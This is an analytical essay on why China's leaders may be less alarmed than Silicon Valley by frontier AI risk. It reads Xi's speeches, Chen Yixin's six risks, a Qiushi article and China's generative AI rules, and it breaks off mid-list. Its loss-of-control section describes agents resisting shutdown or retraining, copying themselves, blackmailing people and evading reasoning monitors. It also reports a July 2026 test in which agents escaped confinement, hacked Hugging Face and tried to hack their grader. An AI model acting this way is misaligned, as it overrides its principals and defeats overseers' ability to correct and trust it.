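# Why China's leaders may be less alarmed than Silicon Valley by frontier AI risk

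## Who is being compared, and what "less alarmed" could mean

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In September 2026, senior people at the San Francisco AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic warned that such models might soon escape human control and could even kill everyone. The head of Anthropic asked the industry to slow down. On 13 September, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on the dangers of AI. According to The Straits Times' opinion column *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), he worried most about deepfakes and influence operations that could ruin social stability, and he did not mention human extinction. Whether China's leaders are less alarmed than Silicon Valley depends on who is being compared and what "alarmed" means.

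### Who decides in China

"The leadership" here means Xi Jinping, the Politburo and the ministers who speak with their authority. The opinions of Chinese scientists, companies and the public are only indirect evidence of what the leadership thinks. AI policy originates with the Communist Party and the State Council, China's cabinet, as the law firm Covington (2024) explains. The highest bodies are the Politburo, which has 24 members according to the Asia Society, a New York research and cultural organisation, and its Standing Committee of seven. In March 2023 the party announced a Central Science and Technology Commission beneath them to strengthen its control of science policy.

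Ministries treat Xi's words as assignments. On 25 April 2025 he gave the Politburo instructions on AI, and on 3 June the heads of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology met to turn them into a work plan. The minister, Li Lecheng, presented the meeting as a response to Xi's "important instructions", according to the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group. This is one reason outsiders read official texts closely, including those in *Qiushi*, the theoretical journal of the party's Central Committee. The journal's website also publishes less authoritative commentary.

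The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates online content and most public AI services. It is both a state agency and the office of the party's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. According to the Asia Society, Xi set up the commission as a "leading group" in 2014 and chaired it until 2023, when he reportedly handed the chair to his close ally Cai Qi. Under the national AI plan of 2017, the Ministry of Science and Technology coordinated the work and the CAC had a marginal role, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank. By 2023 the CAC clearly led AI regulation, though the Carnegie Endowment (2023) thought its position might weaken once regulation moved beyond online content, the field it knew best. The agency that writes most of the rules therefore worked on censorship before it worked on AI, and its rules may reflect its own remit as much as Xi's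 fears.

Other ministries handle parts of AI policy. *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, by the China researcher Matt Sheehan, lists the industry ministry, which co-signs the CAC's AI regulations and does much of the technical work behind them; the police ministry, which handles law enforcement; and the foreign ministry, which leads AI diplomacy. The science ministry now serves as the office of the party's new science commission and concentrates on strategic planning. Chen's ministry, the Ministry of State Security, is the civilian intelligence service. It deals with espionage, subversion and threats to party rule, so Chen probably sees AI in those terms.

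### Whom "Silicon Valley" stands for

On the American side, the comparison covers the heads of AI companies and AI safety researchers, but not the US government. President Donald Trump said around the same time that "very negative forces" were raising fears of things that "won't happen", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

The comparison is uneven because it sets China's rulers against Silicon Valley's business leaders and their employees, who see unreleased models every day and can publish their fears, or resign over them, without asking a government. A gap between the two groups might come from nationality, but it might equally come from the difference between governing a country and building a model.

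### Loss of control

Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. The argument that this could happen does not depend on the systems being conscious or hating anyone.

Engineers train a modern AI model by repeating a simple optimisation step many times on an enormous amount of computing power, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and they cannot fully describe how the resulting system works overall. *An Alien Mind*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), describes AI as "grown more than designed". Training may reward something other than what the makers wanted, and the difference may show only when the system meets situations unlike those it trained on. The system may then pursue an unintended goal, in the sense that its actions keep steering towards an outcome nobody asked for.

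A model that only answers questions has few ways to act on such a goal. But companies now run models as agents, programs that carry out long tasks without constant supervision, and more computing power, money or passwords would help with almost any task. Pachocki writes that models are becoming superhuman at breaking in and out of computer systems, so agents will be able to reach all but the most secure infrastructure.

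A system may also resist correction. If people switch it off or retrain it, it will not reach its goal, so a system that plans well enough has a reason to prevent both. It might copy itself elsewhere or hide what it is doing. Pachocki expects some agents to bargain with, trick or blackmail people. OpenAI's main way of catching this has been to read the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but he reports that this method is becoming less reliable. Models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing anything down.

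During a test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of their closed environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share code and open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify). Dario Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their performance. They had pursued an unintended goal and gained access that nobody had given them. But no one was hurt, the economic damage was minimal, and OpenAI could still pause training and investigate, so agents that people cannot stop remain a forecast.

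### Political security and the word *anquan*

A threat model is an account of who or what could cause harm, how, and to whom. In the threat model just described, the AI system itself causes the harm, and everyone is a possible victim. People who hold this model worry about catastrophic risk, the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or worse, including human extinction.

When Chinese officials assess AI risks, they often start with political security, their term for the safety of Communist Party rule, the political system and the official ideology. Threats to it would include a forged video of a party leader, a chatbot that gives a forbidden account of the 1989 Tiananmen protests, and a foreign campaign to stir up unrest with AI-written posts. In such cases the AI may follow its instructions perfectly, and the danger comes from the person using it or from what the public comes to believe.

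Chinese speakers don't have to choose between these concerns, because *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" from accidents and "security" against adversaries. It appears in the ordinary term for preventing factory accidents (安全生产) and in the name of the Ministry of State Security (国家安全部). An official who calls for AI *anquan* may have in mind a model that escapes control, a hacker or a subversive text, and readers can tell which only from context. Always translating the term as "AI safety" will make Beijing sound close to Anthropic, while always using "AI security" will make it sound indifferent to accidents.

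### The warnings of September 2026

On 28 July, before the September warnings, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development, in case that ever became necessary (Fortune, 2026). The signatories included Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao.

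Pachocki's essay appeared on 6 September. He expects that progress could continue into recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the research that produces better AI systems. He writes that no laboratory has solved monitoring and alignment (getting an AI to try to do the right thing by human standards) well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has a shared set of safety rules. He gives no probability of disaster.

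Two days later Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent about three years in AI research, most of them at OpenAI. He wrote on X that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the ...". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported his post along with replies from two Anthropic researchers. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, agreed with Coxon, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human intelligence. Samuel Marks, another team leader, said that more senior employees were generally more concerned. Coxon's post passed 150 million views, according to a Bloomberg figure cited in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026).

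Hubinger's 10% is a personal judgement, and the figure was not new. In a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, cited by Fortune (2026), the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when asked about loss of control as the cause. Hubinger's estimate differed in its deadline, a decade at most, and in coming from someone in charge of preventing the outcome.

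On 12 September, Amodei published his call to slow down, though not to halt training. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and that the Hugging Face incident had shown him what a swarm of misaligned agents might do with greater abilities. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That would be an economic disaster well short of extinction, but he expected the possible damage to grow from there. He proposed starting with outside evaluators who have employee-like access inside each company, which Anthropic would accept at once, followed by common limits among companies in democratic countries and then an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments.

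His rivals agreed within hours. Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, wrote "Dario is right," which did not commit xAI to anything. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised similar outside oversight, according to The Times of Israel.

Other prominent figures in American AI rejected the alarm. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, shared the 2018 Turing Award for the work on neural networks that underlies today's AI. He told a reporter that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He said that the agents in the July incident did what people had asked of them inside badly designed enclosures, and that better engineering would have prevented the incident. His fellow laureates, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, are deeply concerned.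 The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepts that AI carries many real risks but regards extinction by 2030 as a fantasy that distracts from them (Marcus, 2026, *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*).

Critics also suspect that the warnings are a sales pitch, since a product that could end the world sounds valuable and regulation might protect the leading companies. Coxon answered that he had left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested. That is a good defense of his own motives, but it works less well for executives of a company that was preparing to sell shares to the public.

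### Three claims in one phrase

Saying that China's leadership is "less alarmed" than Silicon Valley could mean that it thinks an AI catastrophe is less likely, that it ranks catastrophe below other dangers, or that it is less willing to slow AI development because of the risk. Any one of these can be true while the other two are false, so evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

A rough calculation can separate these meanings of "less alarmed". Let *p* be the probability that a government assigns to an AI catastrophe, and *L* the loss it would cause. How highly the government ranks that danger depends on how *p* × *L* compares with the same product for other dangers, such as unrest at home. Whether it slows its own developers also depends on *r*, the share of the risk that slowing them would remove, and *C*, the loss from slowing them. Slowing is worthwhile only if *r* × *p* × *L*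 is greater than *C*. If foreign companies would carry on, *r* is small. A government that believed Hubinger's 10%, but thought its own restraint would remove only a twentieth of the risk, would expect slowing to reduce the probability of catastrophe by half a percentage point. It might decline to slow down even though it was frightened. No government makes this calculation explicitly, and anyone who considers extinction an unlimited loss will want to slow down even for that half-point reduction.

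Direct evidence on likelihood is scarce because Politburo members do not discuss such percentages in public. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes Chinese policymakers as largely seeing AI as powerful but governable. That view does not imply a low *p*. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also thinks AI is governable, and holds that the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. He is alarmed because he doubts that anyone is governing it well enough.

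Lists, laws and budgets are evidence of which risks leaders prioritize. Chen's essay is too, but it is weaker evidence because a minister responsible for countering subversion and espionage will tend to put them first. The essay doesn't mention extinction, which shows what he chose to stress there but not how likely he thinks extinction is.

Conduct shows how willing companies or governments are to slow down, but it can be a poor guide to how alarmed they are. OpenAI published an account of how AI was accelerating its own research on the same weekend that its chief scientist asked for restraint, as Kahn (2026) notes in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) had explained why in July: the companies increasingly agreed that a slowdown might be necessary, but none could risk slowing down alone.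 In November Anthropic did adopt a limit. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks this so inadequate that he struggled to describe it. Someone judging the companies only by their conduct might think they were fairly calm. An observer could make the opposite mistake about China, where the CAC can hold back a chatbot because of its political answers. That slows the developer down, but it is not evidence that the leadership fears losing control of AI.

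## What Xi Jinping, his ministers and the party's journal have said

Chinese leaders seldom speak without a script, and the Politburo does not publish its debates, so outsiders have to infer the leadership's views on AI mainly from speeches, party decisions and signed articles. Since 2024 these have included several statements about AI risk, which do not all describe the same danger.

### How to read an official text

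Outside analysts usually start by ranking statements by the authority of their source. A speech by Xi carries the most weight because every official below him has to act on it, and a formal decision of the party's Central Committee carries about as much. An essay signed by a minister comes next and commits only his own ministry. Articles in *Qiushi* are approved by editors who work for the Central Committee, but they may express only the writer's opinion. Commentaries on the journal's website carry even less weight. State media's explanations of Xi's speeches help with obscure phrases, but they are written by reporters and don't set policy.

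This ladder is a rule of thumb, and it ranks authors and outlets separately. In the autumn of 2026, a minister published in a minor magazine and an unknown writer published in the party's main journal.

Wording is another clue, because officials reuse fixed phrases and a reader can see when more senior officials adopt one. In September 2021 an expert committee of the science ministry issued non-binding ethical norms that included a call to keep AI always under human control. In October 2023 Xi introduced his Global AI Governance Initiative, a short statement of principles for international rules, which included the same demand. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, treats this as the point at which the top leadership endorsed the principle. He is more sceptical about an older formula, that AI must be "safe/secure, reliable and controllable". Senior leaders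 had used it for years, and he thinks they mostly had in mind national security and China's own command of the technology. In that sense, a chip is not "controllable" if Washington can stop China from buying it.

The order of a list can also indicate priorities, but it is easy to misread. When a minister numbers six risks, the first is probably the one he most wants readers to notice. Chinese writers also build lists that rise to the worst case, introducing the last item with "and even" (乃至 or 甚至). That item is the gravest, though the writer may also think it the least likely.

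None of these methods shows what leaders say in private. They might be more worried than they admit, because open alarm could unsettle the public or discourage companies from adopting AI. They might also be less worried than they sound. A few weeks after Xi introduced his initiative, China signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of frontier AI at a summit in Britain. As Sheehan points out, the declaration placed no new requirements on China, and Chinese officials feared exclusion from international rule-making, so they had a reason to sign whether or not they shared the concern. So it matters whether Xi is speaking to his own officials or to foreign guests.

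### The Third Plenum decision of July 2024

In July 2024 the Central Committee held its Third Plenum, which meets about every five years to set economic and social policy. Its decision contains a single clause on AI safety. In the party's official English version, the country should "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan translates the clause more literally as "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system", which sounds more like a plan to regulate.

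The Central Committee did not define the danger, and the Chinese word it used, *anquan*, is ambiguous. Sheehan therefore looked at where the clause appears in the decision. It is in the part on national security, under public security governance, among measures on disaster relief, food and drug safety, and the prevention of biological accidents and attacks. The item just before it is about cybersecurity. A different section covers content produced by generative AI. He concludes with confidence that the party was thinking of large threats to public safety, comparable to natural disasters, industrial accidents or epidemics, and not of censorship.

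His point about censorship is well supported, but the clause's position is weaker evidence of which disasters the drafters had in mind. A province-wide blackout caused by a faulty AI system would belong beside industrial accidents, and so would a terrorist's use of a chatbot to make a pathogen, though neither involves AI that people can no longer correct.

The official commentaries that followed did not settle what the clause covered. An explainer issued with the decision mentioned AI's risks to jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations, but did not explicitly mention the dangers that Western researchers associate with frontier models. An opinion article in *People's Daily*, the Central Committee's newspaper, did call for research into "frontier safety technology" and for ways to keep large general-purpose models safe and controllable. The drafters themselves may not have agreed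 on the clause's scope. Even so, by the summer of 2024 the party's most authoritative planning document treated AI as a possible source of public disasters, which suggests that Beijing worries about more than forbidden speech.

### Xi at the Politburo study session of April 2025

At a Politburo study session, an expert lectures the members, Xi gives his own remarks, and state media publish a summary. At the session on AI on 25 April 2025, Xi said that AI brings unprecedented opportunities for development and unprecedented risks and challenges. He called for systems for technology monitoring, early warning of risks and emergency response. This was more specific than the plenum's clause and went further on safety than his remarks at a 2018 study session on AI.

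Governments set up monitoring, early warning and emergency response against floods and epidemics, so the proposal fits the place the plenum gave AI safety nine months earlier. It does not prove that Xi was thinking of AI escaping human control, because China's censors also monitor for rumours and respond to them quickly, and a forged video that started a bank run would count as an emergency.

Writers in the state press had to guess what the new risks were. Zhang quoted Xi's sentence in *如何牢牢掌握AI治理主动权* ("How to Keep a Firm Hold on the Initiative in AI Governance"), published in the nationalist newspaper *Global Times*, and then listed biased algorithms, misuse of data, leaks of private information, deepfakes, lost jobs, ethical lapses "and even" technology out of control. The list rises in severity, with loss of control as the extreme case. Zhang then accused certain Western countries of using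 technology blockades to hold others back, and said this too was adding to AI's security risks.

At the session, Xi mostly asked for faster progress. Chen Yixin later quoted one passage of Xi's remarks at the start of his own essay, which Cowhig translated in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*. In that passage, Xi told officials to advance innovation, industry and the use of AI across the economy, to improve regulation, and to "firmly retain the initiative" in both developing and governing AI. He listed regulation as one task among several and did not suggest that development should wait for it.

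### Xi's speech in Shanghai, July 2026

Xi spoke about AI risk at greater length on 17 July 2026, in his keynote speech at the opening of the World AI Conference in Shanghai. He began with questions that he said humanity could not avoid: how people should live with machines when machines begin to think, how *anquan* can be guaranteed when algorithms take part in decisions, how governance can keep up with technology that challenges ethics, and how everyone can benefit when the gap between countries is widening. *习言道｜人工智能向何处去？* ("Where Is AI Heading?"), an article by Yuan (2026) for the state-run China News Service, quotes the questions in full.

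He then made four proposals, which the state news agency Xinhua set out in a commentary, *让人工智能不断增进全人类福祉、推动人类文明进步* (2026) ("Let AI Keep Improving the Well-Being of All Humanity"). The first was openness and innovation, and the second was to "strengthen risk awareness, ensure safety and controllability". The other two dealt with respect for different civilisations and with global governance.

Under the second proposal, Xi said that AI should be a trusted tool of humanity and asked governments to take its "intrinsic and derivative" risks seriously. Intrinsic risks (内生风险) arise inside the technology, for instance from a flaw in a model. Derivative risks (衍生风险) arise from how people use it and from its effects on society. A system that pursues a goal nobody gave it would be an intrinsic risk, so Xi's category could include the danger that worries Pachocki and Amodei. Xinhua's *强化风险意识 确保安全可控*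 (2026) ("Strengthen Risk Awareness, Ensure Safety and Controllability") gives milder examples of the two kinds together, namely technological ethics, data security and regulatory systems, without saying which is which. It also discusses biased algorithms, people who see only information that suits them, and invasions of privacy. But it adds that China is working to stop AI from getting out of control and turning against human welfare.

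Xi repeated his April 2025 call for monitoring, early-warning and emergency systems, and added that they should "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Near the end of the speech, he said that the faster AI advances, the more precisely governments must judge how much to regulate, and the more promptly they must improve measures to prevent *shikong* (失控), literally "to lose control". This is the clearest evidence that the idea of losing control of AI has reached China's top leadership.

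The meaning of *shikong* is less clear. Chinese literature has no established definition of the term for AI, according to *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2026), published by CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Writers generally treat it as the opposite of control, so its meaning depends on what they think control is. A model that copies itself to a foreign server is out of control, but a regulator might say the same of a thousand small companies releasing unchecked chatbots. Xi's demand that AI remain under *human* control suggests the first meaning, but he mentions regulation in the same sentence as *shikong*, so the second is also possible.

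The best-known line of the speech compared AI to a *qianlima* (千里马), a legendary horse that can cover a thousand *li*, or about 500 kilometres, in a day. Xi wanted this horse to run both fast and steadily. The state broadcaster, CCTV, explained the image in *联播+丨面对AI时代之问 习近平以三喻作答* (2026) ("Xi Answers the Questions of the AI Age with Three Metaphors"). Speed stands for development, which comes from lively markets and government incentives, and steadiness stands for safety, which comes from laws, standards and ethical codes. CCTV likened these rules to reins and wrote that China could neglect neither speed nor steadiness. Xinhua's reporters added that making AI safe did not mean putting it in shackles.

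Neither Xi nor his interpreters took the image of reins to mean slowing the technology down, as a rider might slow a horse. In Xi's account, the rules have to catch up with the technology. Amodei proposed nearly the reverse in September, when he asked companies to hold the technology back because the safeguards were not ready. The clearest difference between the two men is therefore over whether to slow down, the third meaning of "less alarmed" set out earlier.

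Xi was also speaking to foreign governments. Just before the conference opened, China had launched the World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai with 29 founding members. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, and said that AI should be a symphony of global cooperation, not one country's solo. He also objected to countries that define national security too broadly in AI and put their own security above that of others, in practice a reference to American limits on selling chips to China. A warning that AI could escape human control suits this programme, since it gives other countries a reason to want common rules and China a reason to host the talks. But Xi had used much of the same language to the Politburo fifteen months earlier, with no foreign audience to win over, so diplomacy is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

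### Chen Yixin's six risks

Chen's essay appeared on 13 September 2026 in *China Cyberspace* (中国网信), the CAC's magazine. Although it came one day after Amodei's call for a slowdown, it was probably not a reply. Chen had written for the same magazine in September 2023 and September 2025, and Caixin's *国安部长陈一新撰文谈人工智能治理* (2026) ("State Security Minister Chen Yixin Writes on AI Governance") presented the new essay as part of carrying out the security plans in China's latest five-year plan.

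China's minister of state security named six risks, and his wording shows who does the harm in each case. The financial website JRJ reproduced his statement in *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026) ("AI Development Brings Six Major Risks and Challenges").

| Risk | What Chen describes | Who does the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Political security | Deepfakes, AI-written posts and automated accounts spread political rumours and stir up conflict, cheaply and in bulk | "Hostile forces" and people with ulterior motives |
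| Cyberattack | AI finds software flaws in large numbers, links them into a route of attack and endangers critical infrastructure | "Some countries and organisations" |
| Espionage and leaks | Web crawlers, data mining and profiling gather state, business and personal secrets, and Chinese users give sensitive data to foreign AI products | Foreign intelligence agencies, with help from careless users and insecure software |
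| Technological monopoly | Blacklists, technology controls, industry standards and closed models keep other countries behind | "Relevant countries", in practice the United States |
| Social governance | Opaque algorithms and poisoned data amplify prejudice, automated decisions blur responsibility, and the law lags behind | Mostly nobody in particular |
| Warfare | AI fuses intelligence, recognises targets and supports commanders' decisions | Enemy armed forces, with the war between the US, Israel and Iran as the example |

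In five of the six cases, somebody is using AI, or the power to withhold it, against China. The AI generally does what its user wants, but the user is an enemy. Chen's remedies follow from this. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that he asked for closer coordination between departments, stronger security reviews, a platform to monitor AI risks and give early warning, and faster work on laws covering AI research, development and use. He also wanted more research on chips and basic software, which would make sense if the danger is foreign control of the technology but would do little about a Chinese model that nobody could control.

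The cyberattack risk overlaps most with Silicon Valley's fears. Chen named two American products, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs that hacking had entered an age of full automation in which AI fights AI. Amodei worried about a swarm of agents taking over the internet. Both men expect AI to break into computers quickly and on a huge scale, but Amodei's swarm acts on its own, whereas in Chen's essay a foreign state or organisation directs the AI.

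Social governance is the one heading under which Chen could easily have discussed loss of control, because it does not involve an enemy and already covers opaque systems and laws that cannot keep pace. He wrote there about prejudice, personal data and legal responsibility. He came close to the subject again under espionage, where he discussed an open-source agent nicknamed "lobster" that had become a craze in China in the first half of 2026. He wrote that such agents have structural problems, but the ones he listed were that outsiders can take over the permissions a user has granted and that private information can leak. He did not raise the possibility that the agent itself might misuse those permissions.

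Before listing the six risks, Chen set out eight aspects of Xi's thinking on AI, beginning with its importance as a strategic industry. The second, in Cowhig's translation, makes innovation "the primary driving force" and security "the baseline requirement". The third, on human well-being, asks for AI that is beneficial, safe and fair. A minister summarising Xi might well include the line about human control in such a list, which would show that he knew the leader's phrases. When Chen turned to the dangers facing the country, he did not list loss of control or discuss it under the six risks he did list.

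How much this omission reveals about the leadership depends on what Chen normally writes. In his 2023 article for the CAC's magazine, he listed cyberattacks, data leaks, disinformation and AI-driven "cognitive warfare", and called the internet rumour mill the most prevalent hazard, according to Liu's *South China Morning Post* report, *From AI to data leaks, cyber dangers threaten China's infrastructure*. In 2025 he wrote in the magazine that the greatest external risk to China's cybersecurity came from countries suppressing its technology industry, according to Jiang (2025) in *Security minister warns of growing cyberthreats*.

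In April 2026 Chen wrote about national security in general for *Qiushi*. Trivium China's *China's spy chief lays out threat landscape* (2026) lists six kinds of threat in that essay: foreign-backed subversion, coercion by hegemonic powers, separatism, terrorism, espionage and the technology contest between great powers. Three of them reappear in September with AI added: subversion becomes deepfakes and automated accounts, espionage becomes data mining, and the technology contest becomes a foreign monopoly on AI. Chen seems to have asked what AI would do for the enemies his ministry already watches, so his September list reflects his job at least as much as the leadership's view. Xi, who outranks him, had spoken of *shikong* two months earlier.

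### The *Qiushi* article on an "intelligence explosion"

Two months after Chen's essay, *Qiushi* published an article with language much closer to Silicon Valley's, 《如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战》 ("How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance"). Its web address bears the date 14 November 2026. On 27 November the journal's website published a digest, Qiushi's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) ("What Practical Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?"). According to the digest, frontier models already show signs of breaking free of human constraints. It adds that AI may develop goals that do not match human expectations during an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发), and that major risks threatening human survival could even appear.

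Those few lines contain most of the argument that Pachocki and Amodei make, without mentioning a hostile force. The first part is also a claim about the present, since the signs are "already" there. The editors kept the passage when they shortened the article, so it is unlikely to have been a mistake.

The article's byline is Qing Yuan (青原), and the digest gives no post or title, whereas Chen signs his essays as minister and as secretary of his ministry's party committee. *Qiushi* does publish articles under pen names. In July it printed Wen (2026), *让技术永远成为人的工具* ("Let Technology Always Remain a Human Tool"), under the pen name Wen Ping. Qing Yuan may be another pen name, in which case the real author could be a member of the journal's staff or a group of officials. The article therefore appeared in a higher-ranking outlet than Chen's September essay, but its author's rank is unknown.

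Matt Sheehan considers the passage the strongest language on existential risk yet to appear in so authoritative a Chinese outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence*, a survey of reactions by jacquesthibs (2026) on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk. A comparison with earlier texts supports his view. The Third Plenum decision did not specify the danger, and Xi spoke in July of preventing *shikong* without saying what would follow if prevention failed. *Qiushi*'s website had published a commentary in July by Zhong (2026), *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口"锅"？* ("Who Takes the Blame If AI Gets Out of Control?"), but web commentaries carry the least authority.

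Readers disagree about how to translate 智能爆发. In English, "intelligence explosion" is a technical term for recursive self-improvement that keeps accelerating. According to jacquesthibs, some Chinese readers understand the phrase more loosely, as an "intelligence burst". This reading is possible because *baofa* (爆发) is the word for a volcano's eruption or an epidemic's outbreak, while the word for a bomb's explosion is *baozha* (爆炸). On the looser reading, Qing Yuan may mean only that AI is advancing very quickly.

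Two things favour the stronger reading. Earlier, the digest describes advanced agents that show signs of continual "self-evolution" and whose limits the usual methods of assessment can hardly predict, so it already includes the idea of AI improving itself. Well-connected Chinese scientists also already knew the technical concept. Wen Gao, who runs a major AI laboratory and has lectured the Politburo on AI, co-wrote a 2021 paper on how a self-improving system could cause an intelligence explosion. Sheehan reports that Gao and his colleagues thought the default outcome would be catastrophic without sufficient countermeasures. In any case, the translation affects only how the danger would arise. Even if the phrase means only that AI advances in a "burst", Qing Yuan still writes of systems with unintended goals and of a threat to human survival.

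A more serious doubt is whether the article marks any change of policy. Jacquesthibs notes that some may read it as the journal's own view, and that it contains no call to slow down. The rest of the digest also gives reason for caution, since the threat to survival takes up only one sentence in a long paragraph about dangers that cross borders. That paragraph first covers forged recordings of politicians, doctored historical footage, AI-assisted attacks on water and power systems in several cities during 2026, and autonomous weapons whose errors could escalate a conflict. It ends with the point that no single country can manage such risks alone. The next paragraph is about inequality. According to the World Bank figures it cites, a few rich countries have 87% of large models and 91% of the industry's venture capital.

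The threat of extinction therefore serves as a reason for global governance, which China is already promoting through its new organisation in Shanghai. The article came out days before Xi met President Trump at a summit in Shenzhen, where the two discussed AI. Someone in Beijing may have wanted the subject in print before the meeting, though nothing in the digest confirms this. The argument may be sincere as well as convenient, but a writer who thought extinction the most urgent problem would probably have given it more than a sentence and suggested some response besides more international cooperation.

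### Ranking, vocabulary and private belief

The texts fairly consistently put development first and treat safety as a condition that development has to meet. Development leads in the order of Xi's four proposals and in Chen's phrase about innovation as the driving force. Chen's April essay for *Qiushi*, Chen (2026), *Enhancing National Security Capabilities to Escort High Quality Development*, opens with the same idea, that coordinating development and security is a major principle of how the party governs. The texts differ in how they rank the dangers. The minister of state security begins with political security, while the Central Committee put AI safety next to epidemics and industrial accidents. Many people at Anthropic and OpenAI rank loss of control first, but no senior Chinese figure has done so publicly.

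The texts also show what people in China may safely say. Officials and scientists there have to consider whether a phrase is politically acceptable, and they can be sure it is if it appears in a speech by Xi or in a party journal. Since July 2026 an official who wants money for research on runaway AI has been able to quote Xi on preventing *shikong*, and since November a scientist who warns of human extinction has been able to cite *Qiushi*. Loss of control had already appeared in more technical documents by October 2025, when *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) described growing concern about it in a Chinese roadmap for standards. Being allowed to use a phrase does not oblige anyone to act on it, but it makes the subject safer to raise.

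The leaders' private beliefs are harder to infer. A Politburo member who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, as Evan Hubinger at Anthropic does, and one who puts it at 0.01% could both approve every line of Xi's speech in Shanghai. The first would want the monitoring and emergency systems because he expected to need them. The second might want them for dealing with hackers and rumours, and might like the line about human control because it appeals to foreign governments.

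Some future texts would make it easier to tell the two apart. Xi called for human control about two years after a ministry's advisers did. If he also used the phrase about human survival, in a speech to his own officials with nothing to gain abroad, that would be much stronger evidence of alarm than an article by Qing Yuan. An instruction to delay a powerful Chinese model until its makers could show they controlled it would be stronger still, because the leadership would be giving up some of the development it has so far put first.

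## What Chinese rules require, and what tests of Chinese models find

Chinese companies must show the state that a chatbot's answers are acceptable before they release it to the public, but the main binding rules do not require them to show that they can control it.

Binding rules are better evidence of priorities than speeches because complying with them costs money. Companies pay people to write test questions, filter training data and monitor the running service, and the government accepts a slightly slower and more expensive AI industry as a result. The rules are still incomplete evidence, because regulators find it easiest to write rules about harms they can already observe and may leave out a future danger even if it frightens the leadership. The CAC's background in censorship may also shape what it chooses to regulate.

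### The 2023 measures

The central text is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other central government agencies issued in July 2023. It took effect that August. Article 4 first requires anyone who provides a generative AI service to uphold the "Core Socialist Values", the party's list of approved public virtues. It bans content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, encourages separatism, harms the nation's image, or promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, as well as obscenity and false information. Providers must also prevent discrimination, respect intellectual property, protect people's privacy and reputation, and try to make their services more accurate.

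Article 17 controls access to the market by requiring any service "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. The wording suggests that the drafters feared chatbots that could change what many people think or help them act together. A chatbot's skill at biology or hacking doesn't affect whether the requirement applies.

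Officials can enforce these duties by warning a company, ordering corrections and, in serious cases, suspending the service. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu describe a CAC campaign against the abuse of AI between April and July 2025. The agency said that the developer BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources and that other companies got better at blocking politically sensitive and pornographic content. By November 2025, 611 generative AI services and 306 apps had completed the registration, according to CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia.

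Article 2 of the measures exempts companies and institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. The exemption makes sense if the aim is censorship, because a model that outsiders cannot use cannot spread rumours to them. But people could lose control of an AI system before the public has used it. OpenAI's agents broke out during an internal test in July 2026, and the measures would not have required a Chinese laboratory running the same test to file anything. Pachocki and Amodei both worry about models that help to build their successors, which also happens inside companies.

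### The national standard and its pass marks

The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard in force since 1 November 2025, sets numerical requirements for how good a chatbot's answers have to be, which the measures do not. The regulator classes the standard as "recommended", but its drafters wrote it to support registration, and a model has to meet the CAC's standards to register, according to the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media. The drafters came from Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek as well as from state bodies and universities.

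An appendix lists 31 risks in five groups:

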